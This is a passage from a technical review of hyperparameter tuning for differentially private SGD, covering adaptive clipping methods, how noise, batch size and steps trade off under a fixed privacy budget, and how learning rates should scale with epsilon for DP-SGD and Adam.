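A gradient of length 8 comes out at 0.999, one of length 0.5 at 0.98, and one of length 0.01 at 0.5. The order of the lengths survives, and very small gradients can fade away. No result is longer than 1, so the privacy accounting is the same as for ordinary clipping with C = 1. Bu and colleagues prove that this version converges at the same asymptotic rate as ordinary SGD, if the noise in individual gradients is symmetric. In their language experiments, searching over η alone cut the cost of the grid by a factor of five. (Liu and Bu later combined automatic clipping with an automatic learning rate.)

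*Differentially Private Learning with Per-Sample Adaptive Clipping* criticizes automatic clipping for giving too much influence to the small gradients of images the network has already learned, and proposes a different weighting. Gradients with norms of 0.1 and 5 differ by a factor of 50 before automatic clipping and by about 10% after it.

An alternative is to keep C but adjust it during training as the gradient norms change. Andrew and colleagues proposed the best-known method of this kind in 2021, and *SoftAdaClip* (2025) describes how it works. The user picks a target quantile, say 50%, and the algorithm makes a differentially private estimate of the share of gradients with norms below C. It lowers C if that share is above the target, say 80%, and raises C if the share is below it, say 20%.

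Gradient lengths change a lot during training. *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (2024) tracks them on six tasks in federated learning, where many devices train one model together, and finds that they rise on some tasks and fall on others, with a differently shaped curve for each. But the paper also proves that clipping at a quantile has a bias problem similar to that of a fixed C. A suitable schedule for the quantile and the step size can reduce this bias, though it adds more settings to choose.

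Setting C to a quantile of the gradient norms also works poorly when the norms fall into two clusters. If half the images have gradient norms near 0.1 and the other half near 20, raising the target quantile from 45% to 55% moves C from about 0.1 to about 20.

Estimating the quantile uses part of the privacy budget, which leaves less for the gradients. *DC-SGD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates the whole distribution of gradient lengths with a private histogram and sets C from that, which also uses part of the budget. Two methods from 2026 avoid this. One of them, *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, adjusts C using only the current weights. It periodically computes the spectrum of one weight matrix, derives a measure of how stable training is, and raises or lowers C within set limits. Because this is post-processing, it doesn't increase ε.

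SlaClip gets its information from the gradients themselves. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlaClip*, start from the observation that a gradient shorter than C leaves part of its allowance unused. A gradient of length C/2, for example, has only a quarter of the squared length that the limit permits. They use the spare room, which they call slack, to carry a message:

1. Attach K extra coordinates to each image's gradient, for example five.
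2. Fill in more of these coordinates the shorter the gradient is, while keeping the extended vector within length C.
3. Add up the extended vectors and add the usual Gaussian noise to every coordinate.
4. Update the weights with the ordinary coordinates. The extra ones now give a noisy picture of how many gradients were shorter than C/5, 2C/5 and so on.
5. Use that picture to set C for the next step.

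One image can still change the sum by at most C, so σ and ε don't change. SlaClip also uses the extra coordinates to estimate the share of near-zero gradients and adjust the target accordingly. Late in training, many images have tiny gradients, and a fixed target of 50% would lower C in response, even though noise obscures most of what those images contribute.

In Zou and colleagues' comparison, with equal privacy budgets and tuning for every method, SlaClip ranked first or second in accuracy in every setting. SlaClip, which uses no additional privacy budget, also worked over a wider range of learning rates around 0.1 and depended less on the starting value of C.

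| Method | How it limits gradients | New settings | Extra privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic clipping | scales each one to a length just under 1 | γ, usually left at 0.01 | none |
| Quantile tracking | moves C towards a target share of unclipped gradients | target quantile, share of the budget for the estimate | yes |
| DC-SGD | sets C from a noisy histogram of lengths | share of the budget for the histogram | yes |
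| Control from the weights | moves C according to the spectrum of a weight matrix | which matrix, how often, limits for C | none |
| SlaClip | sets C from extra coordinates in the noisy sum | starting C, number of coordinates K | none |

With the standard update, any method that changes C during training also changes the step length, because halving C halves ηC. Some of the benefit of adaptive clipping may therefore come from an accidental learning-rate schedule. A fair test would compare adaptive clipping with a fixed C and a decaying η, or divide the update by C for both methods.

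### When stronger privacy calls for a larger C

Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, found that a larger C often worked better at small ε when they fine-tuned image classifiers. This is surprising because the noise grows with C, so it seems natural to lower C when stricter privacy raises σ. Koloskova and colleagues (2023) gave theoretical support for lowering C by proving an upper bound on the average gradient size during DP-SGD training, in which the noise terms grow with both C and σ.

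(They also derive from the bound that the best C falls in proportion to 1/σ³. That derivation sets a sum of two positive terms to zero, which has no solution, so only the direction is usable.)

Rehn and colleagues fine-tuned two vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. ViT-Tiny has about 5 million weights and ViT-Base about 85 million, and both were pretrained on a large public image collection. The researchers used a private version of Adam to train only the classification layer and the scales and offsets of the normalisation layers, around 1% of the weights. The datasets were CIFAR-100 (50,000 images in 100 classes), a tenth of CIFAR-100, SUN397 (about 87,000 photographs of 397 kinds of scene) and Cassava (about 6,000 pictures of diseased plants in five classes). They searched over the clipping norm C, the learning rate η and the batch size together,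 with values of C up to 42 on SUN397.

On SUN397, the best C for ViT-Tiny was larger at small ε than at large ε. It was also larger for ViT-Tiny than for the stronger ViT-Base. Rehn and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each combination and used the divided update, so a mismatch between C and η can't explain these differences.

Their explanation is that noise changes the gradients as well as the update. A network trained with heavy noise learns less, so it still misclassifies many images at the end of training, and those images keep producing large gradients. The measured gradient norms do rise strongly as ε falls. A weaker pre-trained network has the same effect. When gradients are larger, a clipping norm C that used to clip the gradients of a few images now clips those of most images.

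To make this precise, they ask which C brings the noisy clipped sum closest to the true sum for a given batch. With d weights in training, the expected squared error is

$$C^2\sigma^2 d \;+\; \Big\lVert \sum_{i:\,\lVert g_i\rVert > C}\Big(1-\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big)\, g_i \Big\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the noise and the second is the part of the gradients that clipping removes. The best value satisfies

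$$C^* = \frac{N\cdot G}{\lVert N\rVert^2 + \sigma^2 d},$$

where G is the sum of the gradients longer than C*, and N is the same sum after scaling each of them to length 1.

For the four gradients at the start, with d = 2 and σ = 1, C* is 8/3, or about 2.7. Doubling σ lowers C* to 1, as the older theory would suggest. But if the added noise also tripled the length of every gradient, C* would rise to 3. Whether C should be smaller or larger under stronger privacy depends on whether the added noise or the longer gradients have the bigger effect.

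The formula is more useful as an explanation than as a tool, partly because using it would require the unprotected gradients. It also counts shrinkage of the update as error, even when a larger learning rate could undo it. In the four-gradient example, the update divided by C is the same for C = 0.5 and C = 0.1, but the formula gives different errors for the two values.

Rehn and colleagues also argue that clipping reweights the images, and this argument doesn't have the same problem. Clipping multiplies each image's gradient by min(1, C/‖g_i‖), so a small C shrinks the larger gradients of hard images and leaves easy images almost untouched. In the example, the fourth image supplies 70% of the total gradient length at C = 16, 29% at C = 1 and 25% at C = 0.5. Changing the learning rate η can't restore its share, because η scales every image's gradient equally.

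The effect showed up in individual classes on SUN397. Compared with C = 1, a clipping norm of 0.1 slightly helped the easy classes and badly hurt the hard ones when the task was difficult. A norm of 42 slightly hurt the easy classes and helped the hardest ones a lot. *SoftAdaClip* makes a similar point about groups of people. If one group, such as a minority, tends to have longer gradients, a single C suppresses its updates the most.

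Automatic clipping is close to clipping with an extremely small C, so it should do worst where hard images matter most. Rehn and colleagues compared it with clipping at a tuned C, searching over batch size and learning rate for both. The figures are accuracies averaged over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

| Dataset | ε | Automatic clipping | Tuned C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
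| SUN397 | 0.5 | 40.3% | 43.0% | 2.7 |
| SUN397 | 8 | 65.0% | 66.0% | 1.0 |
| Cassava | 0.5 | 60.4% | 63.7% | 3.3 |
| Cassava | 8 | 81.2% | 81.4% | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 78.1% | 78.6% | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 84.6% | 84.7% | 0.1 |

Consistent with the explanation, the gap is largest under strong privacy and on the two datasets with unbalanced classes, and almost disappears on CIFAR-100. Rehn and colleagues merged the validation images into the training set and apparently chose their settings by test accuracy, which gives a small advantage to the method with one more setting to choose. That could account for a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 points, but probably not one of 3 points.

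These results also show a limit of the procedure from Kurakin and colleagues, which chooses C by training without noise. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend a very similar procedure. Without noise, the network learns well and most gradients become small, so a small C looks harmless. At ε = 0.5, the gradients stay large, and the same C cuts far more from the gradients of hard images. Rehn and colleagues expect noise-free tuning to work only where the noise doesn't make the task much harder. They found that batch size also has no single best value across tasks.

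### Will any small C do?

The findings of De and colleagues and Rehn and colleagues can both be right. Once C is below nearly all the gradient lengths, every smaller value gives almost the same update after dividing by C, so the choice among small values hardly matters. This follows from the algebra and holds for any dataset, but it doesn't show that small values are as good as large ones. That requires comparing them, and the result depends on how much the hard images contribute to the accuracy being measured.

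De and colleagues swept C with one network, trained from scratch on the ten equally common classes of CIFAR-10, and found that small values did well. They kept C = 1 for their other experiments, including those at ε = 1, so they didn't test whether a larger C would have helped under stronger privacy. Rehn and colleagues used unbalanced datasets, counted all classes equally, and went down to ε = 0.25, all of which favour a larger C. They fine-tuned only a small share of the weights. They expect the same result when all the weights change, but they haven't shown it.

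For a balanced dataset at ε = 8, leaving C at 1 in the divided update and searching over η alone probably loses little. At ε below 1, or when rare classes matter, such as an uncommon tumour, values like 10 and 40 are also worth trying. The best η may change with C, because a C above most gradient lengths shrinks the divided gradient while the noise stays the same. Each value of C therefore needs its own search over η, so trying three values triples the number of trials.

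## How should noise, batch size and epochs be traded off under a fixed privacy budget?

Unlike the clipping norm, the noise multiplier σ, the batch size B and the number of steps T all affect ε, so a fixed budget ties them together. One approximate relation between them explains most of the experiments. When σ is well above 1, the accountant's formula for the privacy cost of a step simplifies to about αq²/(2σ²), so T steps cost an amount proportional to Tq²/σ². Keeping ε fixed therefore means keeping

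$$\frac{q\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}$$

roughly constant. For ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the constant is about 1.5.

### The price of extra steps

At a given batch size, σ has to grow with the square root of T, and the larger σ applies to every step of the run. The table shows this for CIFAR-10 with 45,000 training images, B = 4,096 and ε = 8. The Rényi accountant gives the values of σ, and the last column gives the length of the noise vector for WRN-16-4 in units of C.

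| Steps T | Epochs | σ needed | Length of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 57 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 1,250 | 114 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 2,500 | 228 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 5,000 | 455 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 910 | 5.8 | 2.4 |

De and colleagues tested which row is best by training WRN-16-4 at this batch size and privacy budget with many values of σ. They used no data augmentation and retuned the learning rate for each value. Validation accuracy was highest at σ ≈ 3.0, which corresponds to T ≈ 2,500, or about 228 epochs (2,500 × 4,096 / 45,000). Accuracy was lower for both shorter and longer runs. They found the same pattern with the 40-layer network at a batch size of 16,384.

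Accuracy on the training images peaked at the same point and was lower in longer runs, so overfitting can't explain why those runs did worse. In ordinary training, more steps almost always raise training accuracy, and people usually stop because the network starts to overfit.

The relation above suggests a plausible reason for the peak, though De and colleagues didn't test it. If σ stays the same, extra steps help average out the noise. Under a fixed budget they don't, because the noise in each step grows with √T and adding up T steps contributes another √T, so the total noise grows in proportion to T, as fast as the sum of the gradients. A longer run still lets the network recompute its gradient more often as the weights move, which helps up to a point. But gradients tend to shrink as the network learns, while the noise doesn't, so the extra steps late in training add less signal, and including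 them makes the early steps noisier.

It also means that a learning curve can be misleading. In ordinary training, a curve that is still improving at the end is a good reason to continue. Under a fixed privacy budget, extending a run from 1,250 to 2,500 steps means starting again with σ = 3.0 instead of 2.2, and the first run's curve doesn't show how well the longer run would do.

### Why larger batches help, and when they stop helping

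A larger batch needs a larger σ, but the noise in each update depends on the ratio σ/B, so the question is which of the two grows faster. For 2,500 steps at ε = 8 on the same 45,000 images, the accountant gives:

| Batch size B | σ needed | σ/B | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.59 | 0.0023 | 14 |
| 1,024 | 1.0 | 0.00098 | 57 |
| 2,048 | 1.6 | 0.00080 | 114 |
| 4,096 | 3.0 | 0.00073 | 228 |
| 16,384 | 11.6 | 0.00071 | 910 |

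Raising the batch size B from 256 to 4,096 cuts the noise in each update to about a third. Raising it from 4,096 to 16,384 cuts the noise by only 3%, and the run processes four times as many images. Once the noise multiplier σ is well above 1, it grows in proportion to B, so the noise in each update, σ/B, stops falling. Small batches do badly because σ appears in an exponent in the accountant's formula. Below about σ = 1, privacy loss rises very steeply as σ falls, so under a fixed budget σ can't fall nearly as fast as B does.

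In De and colleagues' sweep of batch sizes from 256 to 16,384, with the learning rate and σ retuned at each size, accuracy rose throughout, by about 8 points in total. Changes in the effect of the added noise explain almost none of the gain above 4,096. The rest of the gain probably comes from a reduction in sampling noise. A batch is a random sample, so its average gradient differs from the average over the whole dataset, and the difference shrinks as the batch grows.

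The chance that an image is missing from a batch lowers the ε that a privacy accountant calculates, but the variation that random selection causes in the average gradient does not. Because that variation still disturbs training, Dörmann, Frisk and colleagues (2021), in *Not all noise is accounted equally*, proposed much larger batches to reduce it, together with a much larger σ, which does count towards privacy. They used sampling rates between 0.14 and 0.20. Well-known experiments at the time used rates of at most 0.04, and the default settings of the two main software libraries were no higher.

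On CIFAR-10, the study reached 70.1% accuracy at ε = 7.42, with a sampling rate of q = 0.17 and a noise multiplier of σ = 3.12. The best earlier result for the same network design was 66.2% at ε = 7.53, and the study matched that accuracy at ε = 4.21. It ran a new hyperparameter search for each privacy budget, so some of the gain may come from better tuning in general.

Dörmann and colleagues also argued that the added noise can replace a useful side effect of sampling noise. In ordinary training, networks trained on small batches often do better on new images than networks trained on the full dataset at every step. In their experiments, adding Gaussian noise to full-dataset training closed this gap. This argument matters less for private training, where overfitting is seldom the problem and large batches help mainly because they give a more accurate gradient.

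### More epochs for larger batches

De and colleagues also measured how the best length of a run changes with the batch size. They searched over T, and with it σ, at each value of B:

- For small batches, the best number of steps fell rapidly as B grew, and the best number of epochs stayed about the same.
- For large batches, the best number of steps stayed about the same, so the best number of epochs grew in proportion to B.

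The second result fits the table above. Once σ/B has levelled off, a run of 2,500 steps has nearly the same added noise at any larger batch size, so there is little reason for the best T to change. But larger batches use more images per step, so the same number of steps takes more epochs. Their best CIFAR-10 run from scratch used 2,000 steps with batches of 16,384, which is about 655 epochs over 50,000 images.

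In ordinary training with a fixed number of epochs, a larger batch usually leaves test accuracy unchanged or lowers it. Someone who carries that habit over and raises B without allowing more epochs will miss much of the benefit. De and colleagues advise people who are short of computing power to choose a moderate batch size, around 2,048 for this dataset and network. In the table, that batch size has only 9% more noise per update than 4,096, at half the number of epochs. (The best learning rate also stops rising with B at about the point where the best number of epochs starts to rise.)

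For a dataset of a different size, the batch size should be chosen again by the same method, which Ponomareva and colleagues also recommend, rather than set to 2,048. With the number of steps fixed, the practitioner uses the accountant to compute σ for a range of batch sizes and picks one near the point where σ/B levels off. This requires no training and no access to the images, only a count of them.

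### Fewer steps for a tighter budget

A smaller ε requires more noise per step, fewer steps, or both, and it isn't obvious which is best. De and colleagues found that the best number of steps grew roughly in proportion to ε when other settings were fixed. They used this rule to reduce the number of trials when fine-tuning the last layer of NF-ResNet-200 on ImageNet with batches of 262,144. At ε = 8, they used T = 4,000 steps, or about 800 epochs, with a noise multiplier of σ = 9.1. Each time they halved ε, they halved T, recalculated σ with the privacy accountant, and kept the learning rate unchanged.

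Their own settings only partly support the rule. The table lists the number of steps, with σ in brackets, for four of their experiments. The batch size is the same within each column.

| ε | CIFAR-10 from scratch (WRN-16-4) | CIFAR-10 after CIFAR-100 (WRN-40-4) | ImageNet, last layer (NF-ResNet-200) | ImageNet, last layer (NFNet-F3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 875 (10.0) | 164 (5.0) | 500 (21.2) | 1,000 (29.9) |
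| 2 | 1,125 (6.0) | 906 (6.0) | 1,000 (15.7) | 1,000 (15.8) |
| 4 | 1,687 (4.0) | 2,171 (5.0) | 2,000 (11.8) | 1,000 (8.4) |
| 8 | 2,468 (3.0) | 7,226 (5.0) | 4,000 (9.1) | 1,000 (4.6) |

In training from scratch, T rose 2.8-fold while ε rose 8-fold. In the second column, where the network was pretrained on a different set of small photographs, T rose 44-fold, though the learning rate also dropped from 1 to 0.1. The third column follows the rule exactly, but only because De and colleagues imposed it, so it is not evidence for the rule. The four runs in the fourth column did not follow the rule. They all took 1,000 steps, and they include De and colleagues' best ImageNet result.

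In the columns where De and colleagues searched for the best setting, a tighter budget called for fewer steps, and σ rose less than it would have if the number of steps, T, had stayed the same. Someone with a good setting at ε = 8 who needs one at ε = 4 could reasonably start with half the steps, then also try the original number. The results support only the direction of the change, so it would be unwise to skip the second trial.

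### When the number of epochs is fixed

So far, larger batches have come with more epochs, which many people don't have the computing power to run. The computation in a run depends mostly on how many images it processes, so a limited computing budget limits the number of epochs. With the number of epochs fixed, doubling the batch size halves the number of steps.

Rehn and colleagues studied this case and found that the usual way of choosing a batch size fails. That method looks for the point where σ/B levels off, which works when T is fixed. With a fixed number of epochs, σ/B keeps falling as B grows until the batch contains the whole dataset, so the method would always lead to a full-dataset batch. Over eight epochs, that means only eight updates, and accuracy was worse than with smaller batches.

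They looked instead at the noise over the whole run. The noise in each step is independent of the noise in the others, so over T steps the standard deviation of the total grows with √T. They define the cumulative noise as

$$\sigma\sqrt{T}.$$

The total noise over a run, σ√T in units of C, can be compared across batch sizes without dividing by B if the number of epochs E is fixed. Every run then processes E × N images, so the sum of its clipped gradients has the same maximum length, E × N × C, whatever the batch size.

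Dörmann and colleagues cite a finding by Tramèr and Boneh that σ ≈ 13√q when training on 50,000 images for 60 epochs at ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵. With batches of 500, q is 0.01, σ is 1.3 and T is 6,000, so the cumulative noise σ√T is 1.3 × 77.5, or about 101. With batches of 8,000, q is 0.16, σ is 5.2 and T is 375, so the cumulative noise is 5.2 × 19.4, again about 101. The total noise is the same, but the small batch gets 16 times as many updates. The large batch looks much better when compared only by σ/B, which is four times lower.

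The result differs when ε is large and the run is short. The next table adds two configurations with eight epochs at ε = 8, using σ from the Rényi accountant.

| ε | Epochs | B | T | σ | σ/B | Cumulative noise σ√T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 500 | 6,000 | 1.3 | 0.0026 | 101 |
| 3 | 60 | 8,000 | 375 | 5.2 | 0.00065 | 101 |
| 8 | 8 | 256 | 1,563 | 0.55 | 0.0021 | 22 |
| 8 | 8 | 4,096 | 98 | 0.89 | 0.00022 | 9 |

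At ε = 8, the small batch has more than twice the cumulative noise of the large one. Both values of σ are below 1, where small batches become expensive. (The totals for 60 epochs and for eight can't be compared with each other, because the longer run also has far more signal.)

Rehn and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-100 with a private version of Adam, for several numbers of epochs and values of ε between 0.5 and 8. They tuned the learning rate and clipping norm separately for every batch size. At small ε, the cumulative noise was almost the same over a wide range of batch sizes, and moderate batches could beat large ones. At large ε, this range was narrower, and larger batches did better.

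The choice of batch size depends on both cumulative noise and the number of steps, since a run needs enough steps to learn. On CIFAR-100, the minimum was about 20 steps, regardless of the number of epochs. With eight epochs over 50,000 images, that rules out batches above about 20,000. Among the batch sizes that allow enough steps, the proposed rule is to use the smallest one whose cumulative noise is close to the lowest available.

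The cumulative noise is easy to compute in advance, but the minimum number of steps differs between datasets, so someone with a new dataset has to find it by running trials or guess it from similar tasks. The figure of 20 steps also comes from fine-tuning, and a network trained from scratch needs far more, as De and colleagues' 2,500 steps suggest.

The distinction between fixed steps and fixed epochs explains some of the contradictory advice about batch size. Abadi and colleagues suggested a batch size near √N, which is only 224 for 50,000 images. Mehta and colleagues (2023) found that some image models kept improving up to batches of a million. Tramèr and Boneh reported that batch size made very little difference when they scaled the learning rate in proportion to B. With a fixed number of epochs, that scaling makes the total noise added to the weights proportional to σ√T, which is the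 same at every batch size under their formula for σ. Their result is therefore expected, but it would not hold with a fixed number of steps or with σ well below 1.

For a run that can last hundreds of epochs, a large batch is better, up to the batch size where σ/B levels off or slightly beyond. For a run of ten epochs at ε = 1, it makes sense to include moderate batches in the search.

### A lower limit on the noise

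All these trade-offs start from a chosen ε and let the accountant determine σ. One can also ask how small σ could ever be before the guarantee becomes meaningless. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, prove a lower limit for a single epoch of M updates on shuffled data. Either

$$\sigma \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln M}},$$

or an attacker can tell with substantial success whether a particular image was in the training set.

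The attacker in the proof is the one that differential privacy normally assumes, and is very strong. This attacker sees the noisy gradient from every step, and also knows the batch sizes and the sum of all the other images' clipped gradients in each batch. The proof also considers the worst case, in which the target image has a gradient at least as long as C. The attack then works as follows:

1. At each step, subtract the known gradients from the noisy sum. What remains is pure noise, or noise plus the target image's gradient.
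2. Measure the remainder along the direction of the target's gradient, in units of the noise's standard deviation. This gives M numbers. If the target was in the training set, one of them has been shifted upwards by 1/σ.
3. Take the largest of the M numbers, and conclude that the target was in the training set if it exceeds 1/σ.

The largest of M numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution is seldom much above √(2 ln M). If 1/σ is at least that large, pure noise rarely passes the test, while the shifted number passes it half the time. For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, M is 390 and the limit is σ = 0.29. Below that limit, this attack raises a false alarm at most 12% of the time and detects the target at least half the time. Its false-alarm and miss rates add up to at most about 0.56, compared with 1 for guessing.

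If each image enters the batches independently at random, the target image has a 37% chance of never being drawn in an epoch. This makes the attacker's guaranteed advantage over guessing 37% smaller but doesn't change the limit on σ.

The limit falls very slowly as M grows. With batches of 256, it is 0.24 for ImageNet and still 0.17 for a dataset of 5.8 billion images. So collecting more data and taking more steps is not enough to make σ negligible, at least against this attacker.

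In practice, the theorem hardly restricts anyone who starts from a reasonable ε. Staying above the limit is necessary for good privacy but far from sufficient. Using a separate accountant, Ertan and van Dijk found that σ = 0.29 on CIFAR-10 gives an ε of at least 19.5 after one epoch and 103.7 after ten. Every σ in the tables above is higher than 0.29, and De and colleagues' best value for WRN-16-4 at ε = 8 is about ten times as high. The theorem is mainly a warning against very small values of σ that a looser analysis might seem to justify. It covers only one epoch, and Ertan and van Dijk leave a limit for longer training as an open problem.

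They also argue that even this little noise severely damages accuracy, but their experiments on this point are less convincing. A ResNet-18 trained for ten epochs on shuffled CIFAR-10 fell from 80.1% without noise or clipping to 40.4% with σ = 0.29. The batch size was only 128, so σ/B was about 0.0023, three times the value in De and colleagues' runs with σ = 3.0. With batches of 512 and a slightly higher σ of 0.33, the same network reached 59.8%, compared with 70.5% without noise. They also chose the learning rate in training without noise and kept it for the private runs, where a different one might have worked better.

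## How should the learning rate and weight decay be set?

Changing the learning rate η or the weight decay λ does not affect ε, because neither is part of the privacy calculation. But η multiplies the noise as well as the gradient, and λ determines how long the noise from each step stays in the weights. Values that work in ordinary training therefore rarely suit private training.

*Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2020) measures how much noise lowers the best learning rate. Several small classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10 with clipping and a batch size of 512, both with and without noise. A rate of 4 was close to the best without noise, and a rate of 0.25 was close to the best with it. At a rate of 4, all the classifiers learned quickly without noise but did very badly with it, while at 0.25 they learned at about the same speed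 either way. Someone who tunes the learning rate without noise and then reuses it for private training may therefore start with a rate 16 times too high.

### The noise a run leaves in each weight

One step of DP-SGD, in the form that divides the clipped gradient by C, adds noise with a standard deviation of ησ/B to every weight. The noise in each step is independent of the rest, so after T steps without weight decay the accumulated noise in one weight has a standard deviation of

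$$\frac{\eta\,\sigma\sqrt{T}}{B}.$$

For η = 2, σ = 3, T = 2,500 and B = 4,096, the noise in a typical weight by the end of the run is about 0.07. De and colleagues use Glorot initialisation, which draws random starting weights with a spread that depends on the size of the layer. In most layers of WRN-16-4, that spread is between 0.02 and 0.04, so the final noise is about two to four times as large as a typical starting weight. Their best run at ε = 8 used η = 4, which doubles the noise to 0.15.

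Most of this noise lies in directions that hardly affect the error, but there must be a limit to how much noise the weights can tolerate. A recent theoretical analysis suggests that the best learning rate is the one at which a training run reaches that limit.

### How the best learning rate depends on ε

Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings*, approximate the sequence of training steps by a stochastic differential equation, which describes motion that combines a drift with random shocks. The drift comes from the clipped gradient, and the shocks come from the privacy noise and the random choice of batches.

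From this equation they derive an upper bound on the average squared length of the true gradient over the run, which is small when the network is close to a solution. If C = 1 and the privacy noise outweighs the batch noise, the part of the bound that depends on η is proportional to

$$\frac{f_0}{\eta T} \;+\; \eta\, d L\,\frac{\sigma^2}{B^2},$$

where f₀ is the error at the start, d is the number of weights and L is a limit on how sharply the error curves. With a very small η the first term is large, because the weights don't get far in T steps. With a large η the noise term takes over. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

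$$\frac{\eta\,\sigma\sqrt{T}}{B} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{f_0}{dL}} .$$

The left side is the noise the run leaves in each weight. The right side depends on the network and the data but not on the privacy budget. So at every ε, the best η leaves the same amount of noise in the weights.

Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues state the result in terms of ε. Under a fixed budget, σ is roughly proportional to q√T/ε, which makes the best η proportional to εN/T. For a fixed number of steps, the best learning rate for DP-SGD is therefore linear in ε. But once ε is large enough for batch noise to outweigh privacy noise, the best η no longer depends on ε.

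They tested the rule with logistic regression, a simple classifier, on IMDB film reviews and Stack Overflow posts, tuning η and C separately at each ε. In the first round, DP-SGD did much worse than the adaptive methods at small ε, and its best η stopped falling as ε decreased, contrary to the theory. This happened because the search grid didn't include low enough values of η. With a wider grid, the best η followed the linear rule and DP-SGD matched the adaptive methods. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues suggest that the same problem may explain some earlier reports that DP-SGD performs poorly under strict privacy.

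### Checking the rule against image classifiers

Logistic regression on text is a long way from a deep image network, and the derivation minimises an upper bound and not the error itself. De and colleagues' published settings allow a rough check. For WRN-16-4 on CIFAR-10, their search chose these values:

| ε | η | σ | T | Noise left in each weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 875 | 0.144 |
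| 8 | 4 | 3 | 2,468 | 0.146 |

The two values of ησ√T/B are almost identical, although σ and T each differ about threefold between the two runs. A match this close must be partly luck, since a grid search finds η only approximately. The comparison also shows why "linear in ε" is a poor rule if the number of steps changes too. The privacy budget ε grew eightfold, but η only doubled, because the run at ε = 8 was also longer.

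The fine-tuning runs on CIFAR-10 after pre-training on CIFAR-100 are a harder test. There, η fell from 1 to 0.1 as ε rose from 1 to 8, the opposite of what a simple linear rule would give. But the number of steps also rose from 164 to 7,226, with σ at 5 in both runs, so keeping the noise in the weights constant would require η to fall by a factor of 6.6. It actually fell by a factor of 10, so the constant-noise rule gives the right direction and roughly the right size.

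It also fits how the best η depends on batch size. De and colleagues retuned η at each batch size and found that the best value grew in proportion to B for small batches and was constant for large ones. Tramèr and Boneh had already suggested scaling η linearly with B, which De and colleagues' sweep supports only for small batches.

For small batches, the best number of epochs hardly changes with the batch size B, so σ√T stays roughly constant and the learning rate η has to grow in proportion to B to keep the noise in the weights the same. This is only approximate when σ is below 1, because σ√T then varies slightly. For large batches, the best number of steps T and the ratio σ/B are both constant, so η should be constant too. Ordinary training has a similar pattern, caused by batch noise alone.

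Raising the batch size B from 256 to 1,024 will probably require a learning rate η about four times as large, but if B goes from 4,096 to 16,384, tuning can start from the old η.

### Why Adam needs less retuning

Adaptive optimisers react to noise differently. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues analyse DP-SignSGD, which looks only at the sign of each coordinate of the noisy gradient and moves the weight up or down by exactly η. Few people use it, but it is much easier to analyse than Adam and behaves similarly. Its best learning rate is

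$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{f_0}{dLT}},$$

which contains neither ε nor σ. In their experiments, the best η for a private version of Adam was also almost the same at every ε.

Adam divides each step by a running measure of recent gradient sizes. In private training, most of that measure is usually noise, so doubling σ roughly doubles the divisor and halves the gradient's contribution to the step. Adam therefore automatically makes the learning-rate adjustment that DP-SGD users must make by hand.

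Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues found that DP-SGD and the adaptive methods performed about equally well when η was tuned separately at each ε. When η was tuned once and then kept fixed, the adaptive methods did better as privacy became stricter. In their bounds, the final error grows as 1/ε² for DP-SGD and as 1/ε for DP-SignSGD, and in the experiments DP-SGD sometimes diverged at small ε. However, DP-SignSGD learns more slowly as ε falls, while the speed of DP-SGD doesn't depend on ε.

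Chooi, Cong and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from images in *DP-AdamW*. They trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a private version of AdamW, a form of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. The best η was 0.0015 at ε = 1 and ε = 3, and 0.002 at ε = 7. They also tried a variant that subtracts the noise's expected contribution from Adam's divisor. Its best η rose from 0.0001 at ε = 1 to 0.0004 at ε = 7, which makes sense because the divisor no longer grows with σ.

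However, in a task of classifying papers in a citation network, the best η for the standard version fell by two thirds as ε rose from 3 to 12. So a constant η is a good starting point with Adam, but the best η can still change with ε.

The formulas also give a starting point for someone who has tuned η at one budget and now needs half the ε:

| Change in the run | Change in σ | DP-SGD | DP-Adam |
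|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of steps | doubles | halve η | keep η |
| Half as many steps | rises by a factor of 1.4 | keep η | raise η by a factor of 1.4 |

The last row for DP-SGD matches the shortcut that De and colleagues used when fine-tuning on ImageNet, though they didn't test other rates. A short search around the predicted value is still worthwhile. For DP-SGD, it should extend well below the old η, since a grid whose lowest rate is too high can make the method look worse than it is.

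### Learning-rate schedules

In ordinary training, people usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run so that the weights can settle. There is a good argument for doing this with DP-SGD too, because the gradients tend to shrink during training while the noise does not.

De and colleagues nevertheless saw no benefit from lowering η during training and used a constant rate in all their experiments. One likely reason is that their running average of the weights already provides most of the benefit of a falling learning rate. They don't give figures for the comparison, so it is unclear how thoroughly they tested it.

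*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) lists the four changes that helped most in fine-tuning large image networks, in order of importance: replacing batch normalisation in a way that keeps signals at a steady size, using much larger batches, tuning σ, and averaging the weights. Neither a learning-rate schedule nor weight decay is on the list.

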